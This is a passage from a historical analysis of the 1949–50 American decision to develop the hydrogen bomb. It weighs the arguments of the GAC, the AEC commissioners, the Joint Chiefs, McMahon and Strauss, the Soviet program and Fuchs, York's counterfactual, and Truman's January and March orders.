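McMahon objected that many small bombs could do the work of one large one. By the two-thirds rule for blast, a Super would destroy as much ground as about 22 to 100 fission bombs, depending on its size. At the upper end, the 100 bombs would do this with only a tenth of the Super's energy because they would spread it more evenly over the ground. Fermi and Rabi estimated that a Super would destroy 150 to about 1,000 square miles, a circle roughly 7 to 18 miles in radius. McMahon told Truman that 143 fission bombs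 could destroy 1,000 square miles, or about 7 square miles each, which is close to what Fermi and Rabi's figures imply.

The two sides therefore agreed fairly well on the arithmetic. McMahon concluded from it that the Super was morally no worse than the bombs the country already had, while DuBridge concluded that the country did not need one. In a December letter to Lilienthal, DuBridge reckoned that about thirty atomic bombs could deal with any realistic target as well as a Super could. Each Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take reactor time that could otherwise produce four more. A Super would thus replace about thirty atomic bombs while using the resources needed to make eight. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that a Super would be two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed, which he considered too small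 an advantage to justify building it. A military planner might have found that advantage attractive, and the Joint Chiefs did argue that the Super would use ore and factories more efficiently.

The six concluded from the size of the explosion that using the weapon would mean deciding "to slaughter a vast number of civilians". The committee as a whole had considered whether the United States could build smaller Supers for military targets, and judged that these would have no chance of competing with fission bombs on cost. The Joint Chiefs replied in January that they did not intend to destroy large cities as an end in itself and would attack only the targets they needed to hit to win. Their reply did not show that a bomb that devastated at least 150 square miles could spare the people living around such a target.

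McMahon had a better objection. By his figures, the bombing of Hamburg had killed 135,000 people, the fire raid on Tokyo 85,000 and the Hiroshima bomb 65,000. He asked whether a weapon became immoral because it killed in hours as many people as others killed in days or weeks. The comparison made it hard to argue that the Super belonged to a separate moral category. In his answer, DuBridge wrote that nobody had to prove the atomic bomb moral and the Super immoral, because a country whose moral position was already bad should try to improve it.

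The six were also alarmed that a few Supers might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. They gave no figures, and ten days later the commissioners were still waiting for a tentative answer. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum of 9 November to Truman, mentioned a possibility that perhaps ten such bombs would dangerously pollute the atmosphere.

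The majority also argued that the United States did not need the Super for retaliation. If the Soviet Union used one, "our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective" in reply. DuBridge's calculation supports this with respect to damage, provided there were enough bombs and aircraft, but it leaves open whether a Soviet monopoly of the larger weapon would frighten American allies or embolden Soviet leaders. Acheson asked at a staff meeting on 3 November whether the United States would really be at a disadvantage if only the Soviet Union had the bomb, and why. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), Nitze thought that those who denied the weapon's advantages should have to prove their case. The participants left the question for further study.

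The majority's last argument was that by renouncing the Super, the United States could set an example that would limit "the totality of war" and give mankind hope. Acheson found this unconvincing after talking to Oppenheimer. Arneson remembered him asking, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" Bundy, who generally sympathized with the search for an alternative, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope.

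Acheson was open to restraint. At the meeting on 3 November he had suggested that an 18 to 24 month moratorium on the Super might be the best course, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary". The government would use the time to seek a settlement with the Soviet Union and would go ahead with the weapon if that effort failed. His plan thus included a date for reconsidering the decision and a course of action if Soviet leaders did not respond, both of which the majority annex lacked.

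Oppenheimer expected American restraint to influence the Soviet Union through imitation rather than moral example. In his 1954 testimony to the Atomic Energy Commission, he said that he had thought the Soviet atomic program "quite imitative" and had expected its work on fusion to be the same, so the United States should not set the pace. At lunch on the Saturday of the GAC meeting, he had told Alvarez that the Soviet Union would build the Super if the United States did and would not if it did not. In a December memorandum endorsed by the majority, Manley also argued that American development would help the Soviet effort.

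This argument partly answers Acheson, because a rival may copy a weapon without being open to moral persuasion. But it depends on Soviet physicists not pursuing the idea on their own. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that it had probably been "wholly beyond our power" to prevent this. He still believed the United States would have been safer if neither country had the weapon, because he thought Americans were far more vulnerable to it and far less likely to use it first.

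### The moral argument of Fermi and Rabi

In the minority annex, Fermi and Rabi argued that a Super had an advantage over ordinary atomic bombs only if it released at least 100 times as much energy. A weapon that large went "far beyond any military objective" and would inevitably kill the people around its target. They wrote that no ethical principle that grants an enemy civilian "a certain individuality and dignity" could justify using it, and that it was in practical effect almost a weapon of genocide.

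They also argued that victory with such a weapon would leave hatreds that lasted for generations and large areas where nobody could live for a long time. When Teller was trying to recruit Bethe for the project, Bethe and the physicist Victor Weisskopf had similarly concluded that even a victorious war with hydrogen bombs would not leave a world they wanted to preserve. Bethe stayed out of the project.

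The argument so far concerned only the use of the weapon, so a supporter of the Super could accept all of it and still want the bomb as a deterrent. Fermi and Rabi tried to rule this out by arguing that, because the weapon's destructiveness had no limit, "its very existence and the knowledge of its construction" endangered humanity. They called it an evil thing "considered in any light" and wanted the President to say that it would be wrong to start developing it. This was a large change for Fermi, who had told the GAC in June 1948 that it was unwise to remain ignorant of what was possible.

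Their reasoning is weakest in connecting the moral condemnation to their policy. In the annex, they paired the condemnation with an invitation to other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon, and according to the committee's main report, American restraint would depend on the Soviet reply. But if developing the Super is wrong in itself, a Soviet refusal doesn't make it right. Galison and Bernstein infer that Fermi and Rabi must have considered the weapon essential to the United States if the Soviet Union built it, though the two men also wrote that atomic bombs would be adequate for retaliation against a Super. A more charitable reading is that they thought the weapon evil but were not prepared to bind their country unconditionally. They did not state in the annex what the United States should do if the Soviet government refused.

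### Why Oppenheimer changed his position

In his letter to Conant of 21 October, Oppenheimer wrote that the work on the Super had to be done and that it would be folly to oppose exploring it. But he called Lawrence and Teller "promoters", was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work and suggested that carrying it might take an ox cart. He also feared that the country would commit itself to the weapon as the way to save itself and keep the peace.

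His change of position would be slight if the committee had opposed only a crash program. Its unanimous statement can be read that way, but the majority annex said a super bomb should never be produced. At the 1954 hearings Roger Robb, counsel for the board, reminded Oppenheimer of that sentence and asked whether it opposed only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces his answer: "No. It opposed the program."

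Conant's influence explains more. Bethe, von Neumann, DuBridge and Rabi confirmed that Conant had led the opposition, and Lilienthal thought the committee might well have favored the Super without him. In a 1957 interview, Oppenheimer said that Conant had refused to accept the weapon and had predicted that churches and other groups would support a firm stand. Oppenheimer suggested that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

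The dates complicate this explanation. According to Teller, Conant had told Oppenheimer early in October that the country would build the bomb "over my dead body". If so, Oppenheimer already knew Conant's view when he wrote in his letter that opposition would be folly. He also argued against the Super at lunch on Saturday, before the afternoon debate that Lilienthal recorded. Conant may have won him over between the letter and the lunch, but Oppenheimer already feared relying on the weapon, and Conant could appeal to that fear.

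Oppenheimer had also changed his mind about the Super before. In 1944 he urged that work on it begin promptly after the war. In September 1945, after Hiroshima, he, Fermi, Lawrence and the physicist Arthur Compton advised the government against developing it. Compton wrote that they would prefer defeat to a victory won through such a human disaster. In early 1947, after talks on international control had failed, Oppenheimer uneasily accepted Fermi's proposal to resume the work. His position in October 1949 was close to the one he had held four years earlier, even though relations with the Soviet Union had worsened since 1947, which by itself should have made him more willing to support the bomb. But the proposal for a crash program was new, and it made the danger he described to Conant much more immediate.

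Bundy wonders whether Oppenheimer had a tactical reason for opposing all development, namely that he thought only a blunt position could succeed, though Bundy admits that nobody can know. During the autumn Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any arms-control plan less strict than the existing American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. A tactical motive might explain why Oppenheimer signed with Conant instead of with Fermi and Rabi, but it doesn't explain why he turned against the weapon. The most likely explanation is that Conant's firmness turned Oppenheimer's existing misgivings into outright opposition.

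### The commissioners' memorandum of 9 November

The five commissioners of the Atomic Energy Commission could not agree on a recommendation, but their memorandum to Truman began with a long list of points they all accepted. They agreed that a Super would probably take at least three years to develop, that the Soviet Union could probably build one in a comparable time, and that American instruments would probably detect the first Soviet test. They also agreed that the weapon might endanger the United States more than the Soviet Union, because a ship could bring a bomb of any size to an American port. Finally, they accepted that by 1956 a Super program might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy, compared with continued work on fission bombs.

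In accepting these premises, opponents of the Super conceded that Soviet scientists could build it, and supporters conceded that it might add little to American striking power for several years. All five thought that an American program would intensify the arms race and need the support of leading scientists. But they agreed that only immediate, vigorous action could give reasonable assurance that the United States would have the bomb as early as a determined Soviet program might produce one.

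Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop the Super "at this time", a more cautious position than the GAC majority's. Gordon Dean and Strauss recommended secretly approaching the Soviet government about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If this failed or seemed unlikely to succeed soon, they wanted to develop the bomb, with the Defense Department's agreement, and announce the decision. Strauss also wanted to hear from the State and Defense departments before the AEC advised the President. His colleagues preferred to let Truman ask the departments himself.

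Lilienthal thought that the extra damage Supers could inflict on the Soviet Union was not significant. He worried mainly about the program's effect on American policy. Many Americans already regarded atomic bombs as a cheap solution to their military problems, he wrote, and a still larger bomb would strengthen that illusion. Foreigners would conclude that the United States had given up on peace and resigned itself to war. He did not explain what the United States should do if the Soviet Union built the bomb first.

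Dean was most concerned about that possibility. He argued that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He thought Soviet leaders might put off an aggressive war if they knew that a single American bomb could destroy Moscow. He also saw possible targets other than cities, such as a fleet, an island, a large air base or a concentration of troops. But Dean admitted that nobody had yet properly assessed the weapon's military value. He treated this uncertainty as a reason not to renounce the weapon, although it was also a reason not to rush into building it.

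Smyth doubted that the Super would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviet Union had one. He wanted new negotiations on international control, which he thought would go better after a decision against the bomb. Such a decision would also be easier to reverse than a full-speed program. Unlike Fermi and Rabi, he did not want to make American policy depend on a particular Soviet act or statement, and he recommended an early review if negotiations failed.

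At about this time Strauss put his case to Smyth in three written questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build a Super and might try. Strauss then asked whether the United States could afford not to have one too. Smyth wrote, "I don't know," and asked in return whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped create.

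## The case for going ahead: could the Soviet Union build it?

Strauss's questions to Smyth contained the argument that eventually won. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) put it more formally in a short memorandum to Louis Johnson on 23 November. Four of their conclusions, set in order, make up the case for going ahead:

1. The Soviet Union can build a hydrogen bomb. The Chiefs were cautious on this point and wrote only that the weapon "may likewise be within the capability of the USSR".
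2. American restraint will not stop it. A unilateral decision against the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere".
3. It would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to.
4. The United States must therefore find out whether the weapon works. The Chiefs saw an "imperative necessity" of doing so, because the answer would guide defense planning, preparations for retaliation and research.

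The Chiefs' conclusion was modest, since they were asking for knowledge about the weapon and not yet for a stockpile. They wrote that the weapon, if feasible, might deter war and would give commanders more flexibility if war came. But they offered almost no evidence for their premises. They did not explain why a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable, and they said their reasons "decisively outweigh" the moral objections without discussing those objections.

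The argument was hard to answer because it did not depend on the Super being very useful to the United States. Someone who agreed with Bradley that its chief value was psychological could still accept all four points. An opponent had to show that Soviet leaders could not or would not build the weapon, or that the United States could tolerate it if they did. The GAC's majority had tried to show the last of these by writing that fission bombs would suffice for retaliation.

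The Chiefs' second paper, which Johnson sent to Truman in January 1950, rested on the same premises. In The New York Review of Books, Bundy quotes its sentences about Soviet possession and unilateral restraint as the heart of the paper that persuaded the President. He adds that the Chiefs wanted only a clear determination to be second to none, not a crash program at that point. Truman could therefore see their advice as a middle course between McMahon's demands and the GAC's refusal.

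### What McMahon and Strauss told Truman

In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, McMahon gave the reason the Chiefs had left out. He imagined an attacker dropping half a dozen Supers on an opponent's largest industrial areas. This would free hundreds of fission bombs for use against air and sea bases at the same time, so the victim might within hours lose most of its power to retaliate. A country with only fission bombs could not count on using them after such an attack.

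This was a serious reply to the GAC, but it described a distant danger. The attacker needed hundreds of fission bombs as well as the Supers, and the Soviet Union had only just exploded its first fission bomb. McMahon's scenario also fit an American attack on the Soviet Union better than a Soviet attack on the United States.

McMahon also accused the bomb's opponents of contradicting themselves. They called the Super different in kind from other weapons, yet claimed it would add little to the existing arsenal. He asked why they singled it out if it accomplished no more than fission bombs. The two claims are compatible, because a weapon can kill far more civilians than any other without helping much to win a war. McMahon had a similar difficulty, because he held that the Super was morally no worse than fission bombs but expected it to be militarily decisive. He explained the difference by arguing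 that a single blow would cause more shock and leave less time to recover.

He agreed with the Super's opponents that arms races lead to war, that American cities were the most exposed to the weapon and that Western civilization might not survive a war even if it won. But if the Soviet Union got the Super first, he wrote, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", whereas an American lead offered some chance of safety. He put the cost of development at $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of what the wartime atomic project had cost. The AEC had planned to take eight years, producing a Super by about 1958, but he wanted it done in two.

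Strauss wrote to Truman on 25 November that it had never been American policy to have forces less well armed than those of any other country. He added that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. This was a weak argument for the second premise, because governments also hold back from weapons out of fear or to save money. Smyth favored renouncing the bomb for the time being, and Strauss had a better argument against that. He thought Soviet leaders would not believe the announcement, and if the United States later changed its mind during a crisis, they might read the reversal as a sign of hostile intent.

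Strauss also cited studies made since the AEC's memorandum of 9 November, which indicated that it would take many hundreds of Supers, rather than perhaps ten, to pollute the atmosphere dangerously. He reminded the President that in June 1945 a scientific panel including some current GAC members had recommended research on fusion, which they already expected to make a bomb a thousand times more powerful.

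### What the Soviet Union was doing in 1949

Nobody in Washington had direct evidence that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States knew nothing about Soviet work on fusion until the test of August 1953. McMahon relied on general clues. German scientists in the Soviet Union had studied the kind of reactor that makes tritium, the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was an expert on low temperatures, and Western intelligence's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb had been off by three years. Strauss feared that a Soviet program might be "well along to completion".

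The premise was correct, but Strauss's fear was mistaken. *The Race Accelerates* (1996) gives the most detailed account. Goncharov, who wrote it, worked in the Soviet weapons program from the 1950s and drew on archives closed to foreign scholars. Spy reports on the American Super first interested Soviet scientists in the subject in 1945. In June 1948, after more such reports, the government had the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students help Yakov Zeldovich's group study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Andrei Sakharov was one of the students, according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. They were told to check the existing data, not to build a weapon.

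By 1949 the Soviet physicists had two designs. One, the Tube, was similar to the American Super. The other, Sakharov's Layer Cake, surrounded a fission bomb with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It resembled Teller's Alarm Clock, but Sakharov had thought of it independently.

On 26 February 1950 the Council of Ministers ordered the development of both designs. The Layer Cake was to have the force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton) and weigh no more than five tons. The physicists were to test a smaller model in June 1952, a date they missed by more than a year, and finish the full-scale bomb in 1954. So when Strauss wrote to Truman, the Soviet Union had capable people and a promising idea but had not yet decided to build the bomb.

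### What Klaus Fuchs passed on, and when he confessed

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation from 1944 to June 1946 and attended the conference that reviewed the Super. He confessed to spying for the Soviet Union on 27 January 1950, four days before Truman's announcement. Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed* conflates the decisions of January and March when it repeats the popular belief that his confession prompted Truman to launch an all-out program.

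Bundy and Holloway both conclude that Fuchs's confession came too late to affect the January decision. Acheson was still learning basic facts about the case on 3 February. In a note now in the Truman Library (1950), he recorded as news that Fuchs had returned to the United States in 1947 and conferred with people at the AEC. Bundy sensibly adds that the confession would have mattered much more if Truman had been leaning against the bomb.

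The evidence that the Fuchs case influenced the March decision is much stronger. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, testified about Fuchs to senators in early February. The New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Testimony by F.B.I* (1950) that those who heard him feared Soviet agents had speeded up work on a hydrogen bomb. The Joint Committee first read the full confession on 10 March, the day Truman approved preparations for production. *Senator McMahon "Shocked"*, a newspaper dispatch of that date, quotes McMahon's reaction. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, write that the Fuchs case "definitely influenced" the March order. Their evidence is mainly the order of events and a later remark by Teller, so "probably" would be safer. The committee read the confession too late to affect the order much, but the alarm over Fuchs had already lasted five weeks.

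In 1952, Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether Fuchs had given the Soviet Union a head start. Bethe argued that anyone who followed Fuchs's information would fail as the Americans had, because the early design was wrong. Teller feared that Fuchs had also disclosed radiation implosion, which uses radiation from a fission bomb to compress other material. Scientists at Los Alamos had discussed the idea in 1946, and it later proved crucial.

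The Russian records support each man on one point. Holloway writes that Fuchs did pass on radiation implosion, although he later denied it to the FBI. But the Soviet physicists did not see its use, and neither did Teller until 1951. According to Goncharov, they treated Fuchs's scheme as a backup and never analyzed it. They kept working on the Tube until the winter of 1953–54, when they proved it could not work. Fuchs thus helped to interest the Soviet government in a hydrogen bomb, but he did not give it a workable design.

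### Would American restraint have stopped the Soviet program?

The United States could not have prevented the Soviet research that began in 1948. It is less clear that Soviet leaders would have ordered a bomb if Truman had renounced one. Goncharov found that Soviet leaders had received recommendations for organizing the work by the middle of 1949 but made no new decision until Truman's announcement. A high-level Soviet committee took up the subject within four days, and the order to develop the weapon followed on 26 February.

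This is the best evidence that the American decision affected the Soviet one, and it contradicts some earlier accounts. Bundy, writing in 1982 without access to Soviet documents, saw no sign of hesitation in Moscow, and a *Research note* in *International Security* reported that Soviet writers did not name Truman's decision as a stimulus. Goncharov's dates from the archives deserve more weight than the silence of official Soviet writers. Later American moves had a similar effect. A month after the first large American test in November 1952, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet program, told its scientists to make every effort to finish the Layer Cake.

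But Soviet leaders may have put off the hydrogen bomb in 1949 only until they had finished the fission bomb, their first priority that year. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Beria, who would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. He was a young physicist at the time and had no part in Kremlin policy, so this was an informed guess, but Stalin's record makes it plausible. Stalin suspected that the American plan for international control of atomic energy was a way to keep the American monopoly, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

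The same review quotes Sakharov as saying that he and his colleagues did the work because they believed it was "absolutely necessary as a means of achieving a balance in the world". Renouncing the Super would have weakened this motive but not removed it, because the United States would still have had far more fission bombs.

The second premise therefore holds as the Chiefs stated it. Restraint would probably have slowed the Soviet program but not prevented it. But the Chiefs did not mention that an American program would speed up the Soviet one, as Oppenheimer had predicted. They had assumed the government could keep its decision secret. McMahon thought this impossible, because new reactors, lithium purchases and the arrival of famous physicists at Los Alamos would give the program away. He wanted Truman to announce it at the United Nations, so that public horror would push the Soviet government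 toward international control.

### The failure of the 1949 design

The Chiefs wanted to learn whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible, and within months of Truman's order, new calculations showed that the Super design was not. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant, Cornelius Everett, recalculated how much tritium it would take to ignite the deuterium, and Bethe called the quantity "spectacular". Making one kilogram of tritium in a reactor meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. In December 1949, DuBridge had estimated that making all the tritium for a Super would mean forgoing only four atomic bombs.

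Ulam and Fermi then examined whether the deuterium would keep burning if something ignited it. They concluded that the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than it produced heat, unless its nuclei reacted two or three times as readily as experiments had indicated. New measurements the next year showed that the nuclei reacted even less readily than Ulam and Fermi had assumed. A much later computer calculation suggested that the fuel might barely have kept burning, but it did not show how to ignite the fuel.

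Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that physicists could have made these calculations before Truman's decision, since they already had the data. Richard Garwin, who designed the new measurements, thought those could also have been made earlier. This casts some doubt on Mark's account that the theorists had done all they could by January 1948 without a better computer. They needed the computer for a final answer, but Ulam, Everett and Fermi got discouraging results without it. A few people working for some months could have told Truman that the design before him would probably fail.

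Early in 1951, Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress a separate mass of fusion fuel instead of just heating it, and Teller suggested that the bomb's radiation could compress the fuel better than its shock wave could. Compressed fuel loses energy more slowly, so the reaction can sustain itself without large amounts of tritium. This two-stage arrangement, called the Teller–Ulam design, made explosions of almost any size possible. Because the bomb no longer needed much tritium, the design also weakened DuBridge's argument that the Super's cost advantage was too small to matter.

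Bethe thought the invention owed much to luck. He wrote that the 1950 results would have led nearly every scientist to give up. Teller disagreed, believing that anyone who kept modifying the early ideas might have made the same invention. Both views give some support to the people who had wanted to go ahead. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for a fusion experiment, code-named George, that Los Alamos had added to its 1951 test series in response to the Soviet bomb. Without an order from the President, the laboratory might well have stopped working on the subject before then.

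The 1949 estimates of timing were fairly good. Strauss had expected success in about two years and McMahon in early 1952, while the GAC had given better than even odds within five years. The first successful test took place on 1 November 1952. But all of these estimates were for a design that failed. McMahon had assured Truman that years of study had turned up no reason to expect failure, but nobody had done the studies that would have revealed one. Bethe later wrote that the GAC's technical doubts had been more justified than the committee "had dreamed".

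In 1949, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew how to build a hydrogen bomb. The officials who agreed that the Soviet Union could build one were judging that Soviet physicists were about as good as American ones and would solve the same problems in about the same time. They turned out to be right, but they could not have used this judgment to predict when the Soviet Union would have the bomb.

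### York's comparison of the tests

Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion fuel nine months after the first American success. Strauss argued that if the United States had waited for that test before starting, it could not have expected to have enough time to catch up. York examined this claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by comparing the devices each country had exploded.

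| Date | Country | Test | Energy released | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First two-stage device; too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 megaton | Very large fission bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 0.4 megaton | Layer Cake, built as a deliverable bomb |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage device that an aircraft could carry with little change |
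| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet bomb of 1953 released slightly less energy than King, which used no fusion, and its design could not be scaled up to match Mike. The Soviet counterpart to Mike was the bomb of November 1955, so the gap was three years, not nine months. Bethe reached the same figure in *Sakharov's H-bomb*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990. The gap between designs that an aircraft could carry was about twenty months.

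York then asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the GAC's advice and Stalin had not followed his example. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and tested King by November 1952. In what he called the "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. American instruments detect the Soviet test of August 1953, and the United States starts a crash program at once. If that program took as long as the real one did after January 1950, it would produce an equivalent of Mike in April 1956.

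York expected a delayed American program to go faster than the real one. Electronic computers that had not been ready for the real program were available by 1953, the booster test would have supplied data on fusion, and theorists would have kept working on the Super at the old pace. He therefore estimated that the American test would have come between September 1955 and April 1956. York concluded that waiting would have been safe, because at worst the United States would have been about five months behind, and a country usually needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons. American factories could also produce more than Soviet ones.

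In the outcome he thought more likely, Soviet scientists would not have had Mike to show them that a much better design existed, and might not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans. He also saw a chance, well below even, that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power and could agree to limit the weapon.

Part of York's case for the more likely outcome has not held up well. He suggested that Soviet scientists learned something about the design from Mike's fallout. Hirsch and Mathews developed this idea at length with support from Bethe, who thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to use the information. But Holloway, relying on Goncharov, writes that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, found that even after the Soviet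 physicists had their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way.

American tests still mattered because they showed that a better bomb was possible. Goncharov writes that reports of the Bravo test persuaded Soviet scientists that the Americans had an effective design. The Soviet scientists then discovered radiation compression for themselves in March and April 1954. Without Bravo they would have had less reason to hurry, but they had been looking for a two-stage bomb since before the Mike test, so York's estimate of a delay of several years is a guess.

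York may also have underrated the Layer Cake. Wellerstein and Geist show that it was a usable weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and roughly the same size. By August 1955 the Soviet Union had a larger version ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. It shelved this bomb because the two-stage one needed only about a quarter as much nuclear material. The Soviet Union could have had a bomb of more than a megaton three months earlier than York assumed in his worst case. That would hardly have changed his conclusion, since a bomb that needed so much nuclear material could not have been built in large numbers quickly.

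A more important weakness is that York relied on dates nobody knew in January 1950. If Strauss had been right and the Soviet Union had tested a true hydrogen bomb at the end of 1951, a United States that started only then, and took as long as it really did, would not have had one until the autumn of 1954. York's answer was that the fission stockpile would still have protected the country. It probably would have, because a first test would not have given the Soviet Union the bombers and hundreds of bombs that McMahon's scenario required. But this answer depends on the size of the American arsenal rather than the comparison of tests, and Truman's advisers could have examined it in 1949.

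Bundy accepted York's argument "technically, but not politically". No president, he wrote, could have escaped severe political damage if he had renounced the weapon and the Soviet Union had then seemed to make a breakthrough. The events of August 1953 support his view. Four days before the Layer Cake test, the Soviet premier, Georgi Malenkov, declared that the United States had no monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. Few voters would have cared that the Soviet device was smaller than King or that its design had limits. A president who had renounced the hydrogen bomb would have had to explain why only the Soviet Union had one.

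On this reading, a Soviet monopoly was intolerable more because of how Americans would have reacted to it than because of what the Soviet Union could have done with it. That is a real consideration for an elected president, but it was not the one the Chiefs put to Truman. It also weighs mainly against a unilateral promise, and much less against an agreement to ban tests or a decision to continue research quietly. The argument also depends on public opinion being fixed, although the public had heard almost nothing about the weapon. Bundy criticized Acheson for making this assumption, because he thought a president must always regard public and congressional opinion on nuclear questions as changeable.

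## What was decided on 31 January and 10 March 1950

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the AEC to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and on 10 March he secretly ordered it to prepare to produce the weapon in quantity. Whether these orders were one decision or two is disputed. If the first order left Truman free to refuse the second, he risked little by giving it before anyone had studied the larger questions. Otherwise, the men who said they were postponing those questions had in effect settled them in January.

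### The four recommendations

The Special Committee met on the morning of 31 January in the Old State Department Building. Eleven men attended, because Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal brought aides and Souers brought James Lay, his successor at the National Security Council. That afternoon Lilienthal dictated a memorandum on the meeting, so more of his argument survives than of Johnson's.

Acheson had Arneson's study paper with him but read out only its conclusions, to save time. Hewlett and Duncan summarize the draft, which recommended that Truman:

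1. direct the AEC to determine whether the hydrogen bomb was feasible, at a pace it would set jointly with the Defense Department, while that department worked on the bomb's casing and mechanisms and on a way to carry it;
2. defer any decision to produce more bombs than a test required until the State and Defense departments had reviewed national policy;
3. direct the two departments to carry out this review;
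4. announce that the United States would continue to explore whether the weapon was feasible.

Johnson asked that the second recommendation be deleted, and Acheson agreed without argument. The deletion meant that the review could no longer hold up production of the bomb, though it was not an order to produce it. Truman could give that order whenever he liked, whatever the reviewers were about to conclude.

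Hewlett and Duncan are inconsistent about how long the deleted recommendation would have delayed production. When they summarize Arneson's draft, they write that production would wait for the policy review, but when they describe the deletion, they write that it would wait until the weapon had proved feasible. The review ended in April 1950 and the first successful test took place in November 1952, so Johnson removed a delay of either about two months or nearly three years. The shorter delay is more likely because it comes from the summary of the draft.

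The remaining recommendations were close to the Joint Chiefs' paper that Truman had already approved. The Chiefs had asked for an immediate effort to determine feasibility, studies of ordnance and delivery, and some planning for production. Arneson's second recommendation had been the main difference, and without it the Special Committee had added only the review and the public announcement.

### Lilienthal's case for a review first

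After the others had agreed on the wording, Lilienthal asked to make a statement. He began with the AEC's old complaint that the military never justified the numbers of weapons it requested. The Special Committee's 1949 review had failed to settle this issue. Lilienthal was willing to set it aside, but he thought the Super was a clear case for examining the military's assumptions if civilian control of atomic weapons was to mean anything.

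He then said that the moral issues and international control were relevant but not central, and that even whether to build the Super was not the central question. The United States relied completely on weapons of mass destruction to support its foreign policy, and he wanted the President and the committee to examine this weakness before they did anything to deepen it. If they went ahead at once, they might lose the last chance to base American security on something better.

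This was a better argument than the one he had made in November, because it did not depend on what the Soviet Union would do. Even someone certain that Soviet scientists would build a hydrogen bomb could ask what the United States meant to do with its own. General Bradley had accepted part of the argument on 30 December, when he told Lilienthal and Smyth that he saw the inconsistency in proposing to abolish atomic weapons while counting on them as the only defense of Western Europe. But he saw no other military solution for the time being.

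Acheson also found little to disagree with, but he answered that pressure from Congress made it impossible to put off the decision. Johnson added that they had to protect the President. Acheson had made much the same argument to Lilienthal on 26 January, saying that a delay would no longer produce the calm study Lilienthal wanted because too many people were demanding a decision.

Acheson was right that Congress was about to act. The Joint Committee had heard Bradley and LeBaron on 20 January and the AEC's commissioners on 27 January. On 30 January it had begun drafting a recommendation to Truman, which it planned to finish the next afternoon. Its members were coming to favor new production plants for the Super before any test had shown that it would work.

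But a recommendation from the committee would not have bound Truman. Two of its senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Eugene Millikin, thought the committee should not even send one unless he asked. Johnson had also helped create the pressure he now cited. On 11 January he had arranged for LeBaron and Bradley to brief the committee on the Chiefs' paper, almost three weeks before the Special Committee agreed on its advice.

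A two-month delay would probably have slowed the technical work only a little. Smyth told the Joint Committee on 27 January that the months of deliberation had not seriously held up work on the Super at Los Alamos. On the afternoon of 31 January he added that the laboratory's plan for 1950 was about the most it could do under the circumstances. Recruitment might have suffered more, because an undecided government could hardly have reassured the experienced physicists Los Alamos needed. In February Teller told an audience there that the hesitation of the older leaders was keeping others away.

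Lilienthal weakened his case by not saying how long the review should take or what Truman should tell Congress in the meantime. Arneson's second recommendation had offered a compromise that morning, under which research would go ahead while production waited for the review. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, Lilienthal did not defend this compromise but asked for two small changes to the public statement, which Acheson and Johnson readily accepted.

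### Why the AEC had no seat on the review

The draft gave the review to the State and Defense departments alone. Acheson said a five-member commission was difficult to work with, and he questioned whether the AEC should take part on the same level as a department head. He also pointed to the AEC's legal duty to keep the Joint Committee informed. Lilienthal accepted the first two points and did not deny the third. Smyth agreed that the President might find it difficult to keep advice confidential under executive privilege if the AEC had to tell the committee about the review.

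Congress had required the AEC to keep legislators informed about its secret work, and that requirement now gave the executive branch a reason to exclude the AEC from the deliberations. Acheson was also using Congress in two opposite ways, citing its impatience to argue that the decision could not wait for a review, and its right to information to argue that the AEC, which had asked for the review, could not help conduct it.

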